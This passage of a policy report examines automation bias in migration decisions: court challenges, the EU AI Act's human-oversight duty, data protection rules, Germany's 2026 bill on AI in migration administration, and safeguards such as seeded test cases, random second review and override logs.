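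The Home Office assured the ICO in 2024 that a person reviews such recommendations and may reject them. It had not commented on the complaint to Computer Weekly by publication. The magazine reported that the ICO was investigating, and no decision appears to have followed by December 2026. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports a threat of legal action against the ICO for allegedly ignoring thousands of complaints.

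The allegation that the Home Office made no separate impact assessment for the tagging tool looks the most likely to succeed. The ICO has already formally warned the Home Office, after an earlier complaint by the same group, for failing to assess how intrusive constant tracking by GPS tags was. The ICO can easily establish whether an assessment exists, but to judge the human review it would need the tools' logs, including how long officers spent on each recommendation and whether they opened the person's file before accepting it.

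### A legal opinion on the summary tools

The two AI tools that British asylum officers use have not come before a court. In a March 2026 legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group, lawyers concluded that the Home Office was likely to be acting unlawfully by failing to follow the government's own *AI Playbook* or to align the tools with domestic rules and international obligations. They also saw a potential breach of data protection law if applicants cannot correct inaccurate summaries, and doubted whether the tools met the public sector equality duty, which requires authorities to consider how their policies affect different groups.

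This is advice to a campaigning client, and no judge has tested it against the Home Office's reply. The point about correction seems strong. A summary of Nadia's interview is personal data, and the right to rectification covers incomplete data, so it could apply even if every sentence in her summary is true. She would have to see the summary to use the right. The argument from the playbook is less certain. English courts hold public bodies to their published policies, but a department has room to explain why it departed from a policy written as general guidance.

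### Automation bias as a ground for judicial review

In *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) ask which of the long-established grounds for setting aside a decision in British courts would apply when an official relies too much on a computer. They stress that the courts had not yet applied any of these grounds in this way.

A decision-maker must take relevant considerations into account. An officer who refuses Nadia's claim without considering the policemen's second visit has failed to do so. Her lawyer can prove this from the transcript and the refusal letter without mentioning ACS, which is why Kazim and Tomlinson call such cases simple. The same approach applies when an officer uses an output for a purpose it was not designed for, such as treating a priority score as evidence that someone will abscond.

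Officials must also not fetter their discretion by binding themselves in advance to a rule or to someone else's view. Kazim and Tomlinson cite *Lavender* (1970), in which a housing minister refused permission to extract minerals from farmland because the agriculture minister objected. The court held that he had in effect let his colleague decide. An officer who always follows the tagging tool would be doing something similar by letting the software decide.

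The duty of inquiry requires decision-makers to acquaint themselves sufficiently with the facts. The officer who never opened Samuel's file would struggle to show that they had met this duty. Of the three grounds, this one best fits officers who do not look at the contrary evidence at all.

Procedural fairness, which was at issue in *Haghshenas*, is not among their examples. It might still help where an agency does not disclose a tool's output, since people should normally have a chance to answer material that counts against them. Verfassungsblog makes this argument about German phone reports, saying that applicants who do not know what the software collected cannot properly answer questions based on it.

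Cases are difficult when the letter gives acceptable reasons and only the pattern across many decisions is suspicious. Kazim and Tomlinson imagine a triage system in which every case flagged as high risk ends in refusal. A claimant would need detailed data on ratings and outcomes, which the agency may not collect or release. Even with the data, the agency could reply that the flagged cases were weaker. The study of ICE's detention tool could answer that objection because the tool's recommendation changed overnight. Few claimants can rely on such a change, or on an economist to analyse it.

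### Why so few cases arise

The Afghan woman whose phone BAMF searched knew about the search because she had to hand the phone over. BAMF's daily comparison of photographs affects far more people, but they don't have to hand anything over for it, so they are less likely to know about it. The published cases therefore overrepresent tools that applicants can see, and the lack of rulings on background matching isn't evidence that it works well.

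In Britain, the Home Office still does not tell asylum applicants that software has summarised their interview. Open Rights Group adds that the department has not entered the two tools in the government's public register of algorithms and has released only redacted versions of their impact assessments. The group's later report describes officials who cite national security to refuse information requests, and the group calls the result "near total secrecy". Some secrecy about enforcement criteria is defensible, but telling Nadia that a program summarised her transcript would not help anyone evade a check.

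Applicants also face short deadlines. A claimant in England normally has at most three months to apply for judicial review, and an information request that the agency resists can take longer. The evidence section of Privacy International (2025) begins with a series of such requests, an internal review and a complaint to the regulator, and a person facing removal could hardly have waited for the answers.

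Cost is another obstacle to court challenges. *Unreasonable Immigration Refusals on the Rise in Canada* (2025) calls it prohibitive for many applicants. Someone refused a visitor visa can often apply again for much less than a lawsuit would cost, so a faulty pattern of refusals may go unchallenged for years.

For these reasons, organisations with time and specialist staff have driven most of the cases. GFF and the journalist Anna Biselli published a study of the phone readouts in December 2019. GFF filed three lawsuits the following May and suspended two of them after winning the first in Berlin. Such groups choose claimants with clear facts, like a woman who had offered three documents before anyone asked for her phone. Applicants like Karim, with one altered certificate and an ambiguous dialect, make worse test cases, although an officer's reliance on the software matters most for them.

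## Legal duties of human oversight and the safeguards they require

A statute can set out in advance how officers must check software, whereas courts must wait for someone to bring a claim. The European Union, Britain and Canada all have rules of this kind. The most detailed are in the EU's AI Act, but most of those do not apply yet.

### Which migration tools the AI Act covers

The AI Act regulates systems according to their risk. Its Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk, and four of them concern migration authorities:

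- lie detectors and similar tools
- assessing whether a person poses a risk, for example to security or of irregular migration
- helping to examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, including the reliability of the evidence
- detecting, recognising or identifying people, except by verifying travel documents

BAMF's dialect software fits the third use, because officers weigh its report as evidence of an applicant's origin. The office's photograph comparison fits the fourth.

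A listed system is exempt from the high-risk duties if its task is so limited that it poses no significant risk. Such a system may perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment that a person then makes. The provider, who develops the system or has it developed, must document why an exception applies. The exceptions never cover systems that profile people.

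The exception for preparatory tasks could cover a lot of office software. The Act's recitals mention searching, indexing and text processing as examples. If a German authority bought a tool like Britain's interview summariser, it could argue that the summary only prepares the officer's assessment. A regulator could reply that a summary may well change the outcome if it omits the policemen's second visit to Nadia.

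The Act's definition of AI leaves another gap because, according to the recitals, it excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A tool like IPIC would therefore probably fall outside the Act even if Britain were still in the EU, although it makes recommendations about detention and removal.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes this as apparently the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one the Act mentions.

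The article's main criticism is that the duty falls on the wrong party, the provider. Automation bias occurs in the agency that uses the system (the deployer), and its causes include how the agency is organised as well as how the software is designed. The Act requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people, but it does not expressly require them to give those people enough time. A provider could comply by adding a clear warning and an override button, even if its customer expects officers to clear a case every ten minutes. This division matters less for an agency that builds its own system, because it is both provider and deployer.

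Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can exempt migration, border and asylum authorities where it treats this requirement as disproportionate. The rule would probably not have covered Karim's fingerprint search anyway, because he put his own fingers on the scanner.

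Where the rule does apply, the word "separately" matters. The second person should not see the first person's answer, because in the Maryland experiment a label swayed volunteers as much when they thought it came from a human as when they thought it came from a computer.

#### What applied in December 2026

Very little of this was in force. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new regulation postponed the duties for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, without changing their content. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU only gave itself more time. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Act will take full effect in 2028.

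The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025. Its transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, but they concern people who interact with an AI system, and an applicant does not interact with software that only the officer sees.

Systems already in use may have longer to comply. The Act's 2024 text gives public authorities until August 2030 to make their existing high-risk systems comply. AI components of the EU's large databases, including Eurodac and the Visa Information System, have until the end of 2030 if they start operating before 2 August 2027. The matching service that compares fingerprints and faces is already running, so it has until the end of 2030. Replacing a component shared by almost thirty countries takes years, but the delay means border guards could use these systems, which affect the most people, for four more years before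 Article 14 applies.

### Data protection law and Canada's directive

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU Court interpreted the article in *SCHUFA*.

Article 22 of the GDPR protects applicants only against decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an officer signs the refusal, the agency can say that a person decided, and the applicant has to show that the officer merely passed on the software's result. The *SCHUFA* ruling helps the applicant only where the decision draws strongly on a score.

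The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in British law. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. In substance, this means review by someone with the authority, information, time and competence to change the outcome, though the Act does not spell this out. It requires agencies to consider how far profiling produced the decision, and it lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

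The British Act permits more automated decisions than the GDPR does, provided that people are informed and can comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. It keeps tighter limits on decisions based on sensitive data, such as religion, health or political opinions. The change matters more for visas because many visa applications do not involve such data, whereas most asylum claims do.

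Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that support a decision as well as those that make one, which avoids the argument over whether a decision is "solely" automated. Departments rate each system on four levels of impact, and at the two highest levels a person must make the final decision. The directive also requires testing for bias, notice to applicants and an explanation of the decision, with stricter requirements at higher levels. It is weaker than a statute because it is an internal government policy, and an applicant who thinks a department has broken it cannot rely on it in the same way. The impact rating also depends largely on the department's own answers to a questionnaire.

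### Germany's bill on AI in migration administration

Germany's government wants a statute specifically for migration authorities. The bill by the Bundesministerium des Innern, which went to the upper house on 14 August 2026, would amend the Asylum Act and the Residence Act to create three powers.

| | Training | Monitoring | Internet comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Develop, train and test AI or other software | Find general patterns in procedures and decisions | Check doubtful statements in one application |
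| Data | Data that authorities collected for their cases | Data from completed cases | The doubtful statements and public internet data |
| Biometric data | Not excluded, but subject to extra safeguards | Excluded, unless separating them is impossible or takes disproportionate effort | Excluded |
| Limit on use | The software must serve the authority's tasks | No profiling with the results | An official must assess every result |

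#### Training on real cases

An authority could use real names and dates of birth for training if anonymised data would make the software much less useful. The ministry reasons that a name can indicate region, social background and religion, and that a date of birth helps to test whether a life story is plausible. The ministry wants to teach the software when a decision on an asylum application should be made, which statements meet the requirements and how to check the evidence.

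There is a technical case for training models on files that contain personal data, since a model cannot learn to spot an implausible date from files without dates. But the computer scientist Alexander Steen warned members of parliament that researchers have recovered names and other personal information from trained language models, according to MiGAZIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Asylverfahren* (2026). Deleting the training files afterwards may therefore not be enough to protect this information.

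Past decisions are also unreliable examples for an AI system to learn from. MiGAZIN cites government figures showing that 5,338 people whom BAMF had initially rejected received protection in the first half of 2026. Courts ordered 3,529 of these changes, and BAMF made the other 1,809 itself. Some of the initial rejections may have been right at the time, because conditions in a country can change. The charity Caritas nevertheless concludes that agreement with earlier decisions is a poor measure of an AI system's quality.

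A hypothetical example supports Caritas's position. Suppose 10 per cent of past decisions were wrong. A model that copied every decision would agree with the record 100 per cent of the time and be wrong in 10 per cent of cases. A model that corrected half of the mistakes and changed nothing else would agree 95 per cent of the time and be wrong in 5 per cent of cases. An agency that judged the models by their agreement with the record would choose the worse one.

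#### Monitoring completed cases

The monitoring software would look for patterns, such as whether applicants with certain characteristics are refused unusually often, or whether people with certain names typically come from one region. This could help applicants, for example by revealing if one BAMF office refused far more Syrians than another with similar cases.

The ministry also wants the findings to influence how closely officers examine future applications. It describes the software as detecting patterns in decisions and cites the AI Act's list of exceptions, which suggests that it does not consider monitoring high-risk.

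The June draft forbade using the results to assess or predict the behaviour, reliability or other characteristics of individual people. The August bill instead forbids profiling as the GDPR defines it, which covers only automated processing. Under the bill, an officer who read that certificates from Deir ez-Zor were often forged could manually apply that finding to an applicant who presented one. The applicant would then face closer scrutiny because of other people's documents, which the June draft seemed to rule out.

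#### Searching the internet

Under the bill, BAMF could compare a statement with public internet data if specific facts gave it reasonable doubts and the comparison was necessary to resolve them. The bill's examples of grounds for doubt include a dialect that does not fit the claimed region, unusual stamps on a document, and findings from past cases about documents from a particular place. The search could cover public social media posts but not private messages.

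The Iraqi dialect result from one tool could thus justify using another to search the internet for Karim, which might find a man with the same name who posts from Baghdad. Because the bill excludes biometric data, the software could not compare their faces. This protects Karim's privacy but makes namesakes harder to rule out. An officer could look at the profile picture, but even passport officers accepted about one in seven photographs of the wrong person when they compared them with a live person.

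The bill requires officials to assess and classify every result manually and to verify it "where appropriate", so verification is not always compulsory. The ministry is stricter in its explanatory notes, where it assumes that a person has checked and verified the result before it affects the decision. Neither text explains how an official should verify that an online profile belongs to the applicant.

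Steen also warned at the hearing that the search queries themselves could pass sensitive information to third parties. For example, a website operator might learn that a German authority was looking for a particular dissident.

The ministry contrasts this comparison with section 15b of the Asylum Act, which concerns identifying a person. Searching the internet for a matching face would therefore need a legal basis outside this bill. The government is pursuing wider digital powers separately. In September 2026, experts' opinions on three bills about investigative powers ranged from approval to complete rejection, according to the Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026).

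#### The government's reasons and the objections

The ministry argues that applications keep rising, that authorities lack staff and that similar cases receive different treatment. It rules out hiring more people because of the budget and a shortage of skilled workers. The claim about rising applications is out of date for asylum, where first-time applications fell from about 230,000 in 2024 to 113,236 in 2025, but it may fit visas and residence permits better. An official from the state of Hesse supported the bill at the hearing because existing case data could make procedures faster and decisions more uniform.

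In its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026), the refugee organisation PRO ASYL responds to the June draft by calling for the bill's withdrawal. It objects that the legal basis is too open and could later allow authorities to use AI to prepare asylum decisions or substantially shape them. According to the draft's explanatory notes, development would produce no recommendations on individual cases, but some applications would support the examination of individual claims. Both statements can be true, because building a tool is different from using it, but an applicant cannot learn from them what the finished tool will do.

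PRO ASYL also considers the ban on discriminatory algorithms too weak. At the hearing, Eric Töpfer of the German Institute for Human Rights criticised the bill for not specifying how to measure discrimination, how to test for it or who should do so (Nicolaus, 2026, *KI in Asylverfahren*). The gap is serious because origin, religion and sexual orientation are often the reason for an asylum claim, so the software cannot simply ignore them.

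The bill forbids processing that would reveal only information from the most intimate area of a person's life. PRO ASYL objects that asylum files usually mix such information with other facts. An interview about a secret relationship will also mention places and dates, so the ban might hardly ever apply.

In *Lieber schlecht als recht*, Priebe and Känner (2026) acknowledge the staff shortage but conclude that the bill does not provide the promised legal certainty and data protection.

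The bill is behind schedule. Auswärtiges Amt (2025), a foreign ministry paper that preceded it, envisaged adoption before the summer break of 2026. According to Tech Policy Press' *Germany's Draft Law on AI in Migration Raises Rights and Bias Concerns*, the first draft appeared only on 25 June, and organisations had about a week to comment. The Bundestag's interior committee heard experts on 23 November, and three days later *Automatisiert ins Risiko* (Köver and Biselli, 2026) reported that parliament was still debating the bill.

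### Safeguards on the officer's screen

None of these laws sets out practical ways to stop officers from relying too much on software. Agencies have to choose the methods, and the evidence for them is uneven.

#### Own judgment before advice

An agency can have officers record their own judgment before they see the system's advice. In the Spanish experiments, this improved people's first answers but hardly improved their final ones, so its main value is the record it leaves for a supervisor.

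The method would suit Britain's GPS tagging tool, because an officer can read the file and choose a device before seeing a recommendation. It does not suit a database search, because nobody can judge whether Karim has registered elsewhere until the search has run. It also takes longer, because officers have to read the whole file even in easy cases. It fails if officers enter "unclear" every time and wait for the software's answer, so an agency should count how often they do that.

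#### Equal effort to accept and reject

Users of IPIC and of ICE's detention tool have to give reasons only when they reject the advice. An agency can make accepting advice take as much effort as rejecting it by requiring reasons for both. No experiment has tested this on migration officers. The best support is indirect and comes from research showing that people decide better when they have to explain how they reached a decision.

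If each explanation takes a minute, an officer who accepts 40 recommendations a day spends 40 minutes explaining them. Dropping the explanations for rejections would make accepting and rejecting take equal effort without adding work, but the agency would lose its best source of information about faulty rules.

Officers under pressure may paste the same sentence into every case. A question about the file is harder to answer without looking at it. In Samuel's case, for example, asking the officer for the name on the passport scan would have exposed the error.

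#### Visible error rates

BAMF could print on each dialect report how often the software contradicts truthful speakers of that dialect. This would be more useful than the overall recognition rate, which officers can easily mistake for the chance that an applicant is lying.

The evidence is modest. People who saw a similarity score shifted less towards answering "match" than people who saw only a verdict. A general warning about errors made students check more but did not improve their choices. An agency also has to measure the error rate first, using speakers of known origin, and repeat the test after each update.

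A low error rate may make officers trust the tool too much. An average error rate can also mislead them if the tool is much less accurate for some groups, so an officer assessing a Yemeni applicant needs the error rate for Yemenis or a clear statement that nobody has measured it.

#### Access to source material

Officers can check the software's output only by comparing it with other evidence, such as the two photographs behind a match or the transcript page behind a summary. Access to this evidence helps officers who would otherwise never look at anything that contradicts the software, but it does less for those who see the contrary evidence and still believe the software. Links to the source take little effort to use once designers have built them in, but they don't help officers find a fact that the software left out, because nothing links to it.

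Germany's bill shows how data protection can hinder human oversight. BAMF would have to document each internet comparison and its result, but delete the collected data as soon as it no longer needed them. If it deleted the Baghdad profile before Karim appealed, a judge could read that BAMF had found a contradiction but could not check whether the man in the picture was Karim. The bill seems to let BAMF avoid this by treating the profile as necessary until the case is finally closed.

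### Checks that the agency runs

#### Seeded test cases

An agency can insert invented cases with known errors into the normal workload and count how many its officers catch. This is the only safeguard here that directly measures whether officers notice wrong advice. Airport security does something similar by adding images of fictional weapons to X-ray scans, and White and colleagues recommended the method for checking passport photographs. Seeing the errors they missed may also make officers more careful, as it did in the process control experiments.

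Suppose an office plants 60 false matches in a year and its officers catch 45. The catch rate is 75 per cent, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Reviewing the planted cases at ten minutes each takes ten hours of officers' time, plus the work of creating realistic files.

Officers may learn to recognise the planted files, perhaps because they contain no old letters or because nobody telephones about them. The method works better for matches than for credibility, because testers may disagree about the right answer on credibility. The agency must also make sure it removes every invented person from the databases afterwards.

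#### Random second review

In a random second review, another official decides a sample of cases again. The sample has to include cases where the officer accepted the software's advice, because any errors in that advice went uncorrected. The reviewer should see neither the first decision nor the software's output, since flight crews who worked together were misled by automation as often as people working alone.

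Suppose officers accept 10,000 recommendations a year, of which 500 are wrong, and reviewers check 2 per cent. Those 200 cases will include about 10 of the errors on average. If each review takes an hour, the checks take about an eighth of a full-time post. That is a reasonable use of time for estimating how often officers accept wrong advice, but it leaves about 490 people with a wrong decision, so an agency should not present the checks as protection for individual applicants.

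In asylum cases, two careful officers may disagree without either being clearly wrong. Having a third official discuss these disagreements would help separate errors from differences of judgment, but it would add cost.

#### Override logs

A log records what the software recommended, what the officer decided and why. A useful log also shows how long the case was open and whether the officer looked at the source documents. ICE's override records, for example, revealed the detention tool's error on expedited removal.

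The safeguard fails if the agency treats a low override rate as a sign of quality, as ICE did. An agency should therefore check the outcomes of samples of both accepted and rejected recommendations. Detailed logs cost little to store, but they also let managers monitor staff minute by minute. Officers who fear this may leave files open without reading them.

### Time, notice and the right to answer

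#### Workload limits

Every check on the officer's screen takes time, so an agency needs to limit how many cases each officer handles. The direct evidence for this is limited. In the face-matching experiment on time pressure, hurried people relied on the system more but did not accept significantly more of its errors. Most officers in the British inspectors' survey felt that managers put quantity first, which is a more practical reason for concern.

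This is the most expensive safeguard, and it conflicts with the reason for buying the software. If a tool saves 23 minutes per case and proper checking takes 15, the agency gains only 8. The German ministry has ruled out more staff, so it would have to use some of the saved time for checking. A limit can also fail in practice if an agency caps the number of interviews per week but leaves officers to write the decisions in the evening.

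#### Notice to applicants

The AI Act will require agencies to tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them, but this duty is among the postponed rules. Civil society organisations in Germany want the new bill to require authorities to tell applicants before the decision that a system was used and how, so that applicants can correct mistakes. Franziska Görlitz of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte warned at the hearing that without more transparency, courts might be unable to review faulty decisions effectively.

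A right to answer lets applicants supply information that neither the software nor the officer has. In the two invented cases, Karim knew how people speak along the Euphrates and Nadia knows that the policemen came back, so each is best placed to notice the error. No experiment has measured how many errors such answers correct.

PRO ASYL reports that BAMF refused to release the pictures it shows during dialect tests, and its data protection assessment of the software, out of concern that applicants could adapt their answers. This concern is plausible for the pictures, because an applicant could rehearse a description in another accent. It is weaker for the assessment, and it does not justify withholding Karim's own result after the test.

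A specific notice about the use of automated tools requires translation and causes some delay. A general notice that the authority "may use automated tools" would be easier to issue but useless, since it gives the applicant nothing to answer. Even a specific notice may not help an applicant who has no lawyer and three days to reply.

### Can oversight make a bad tool acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight they require. He argues that the policies then legitimise flawed tools, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the human in charge. They also shift the blame for a tool's mistakes from the managers who bought it to the officers who use it.

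Green would require an agency, before it adopts a tool, to justify using an algorithm for the task at all and to show by experiment that the planned oversight works. The public could then review that justification.

Human review can still catch individual errors. The German ministry gives this reason for requiring officials to assess internet results, citing false attributions, distortions and incomplete data. In Britain's pilot, specialists removed 9 per cent of the interview summaries before any officer could rely on them. Removing a faulty summary benefited the applicant, whatever the tool's general merits.

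Both arguments can be right, because review can be worth having in a particular case without being a reason to adopt the tool. Adoption should depend on how many errors remain after review, and whether officers' overrides correct more errors than they introduce. An agency can find this out only by testing the tool and its officers together.

The main practical disagreement is therefore whether assessment should come before or after legal permission. PRO ASYL, like Green, wants an independent assessment of each planned application first and a specific legal basis afterwards. The German bill gives general permission first and requires an evaluation at least every five years once a system is running. Assessing applications first would delay useful tools as well as bad ones. But a system that wrongly contradicted a few hundred honest applicants a year could affect well over a thousand before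 the first evaluation was due.

### Proving automation bias

Suppose BAMF refuses Karim's claim and he believes the officer gave the dialect report too much weight. He would have to show that the officer did so, and that the decision would otherwise have been different. A wrong decision does not prove this, because officers also make mistakes without software. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* adds that people often cannot agree on what the unbiased decision would have been.

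Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable officers to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A provider can show that it has done so with a manual and a training course, but an officer who is fully aware of the bias can still give in to it. An applicant may therefore receive the wrong decision even though the provider has complied and the agency has assigned a trained officer.

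Statistical evidence that the software influences officers would be easier to obtain than proof of what one officer was thinking. An agency could show officers 40 planted false matches with the software's verdict and 40 similar ones without it. If officers accepted 12 in the first group and 4 in the second, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and a regulator could order changes. The result would still not prove that the software had decided a particular person's case. To establish that, a court would need the officer's log from the case, or a rule requiring the agency to prove careful review whenever it has kept no log.

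*Automation Bias in the AI Act* proposes, as a more modest remedy, that the technical standards detailing the Act refer to current research on automation bias, so that providers cannot rely on a warning label after experiments have shown that it does not work. This would help only with causes that a provider controls. The article therefore also raises the question of whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias itself, instead of merely requiring awareness of it. Such a rule could apply to the agency that sets the officer's caseload.
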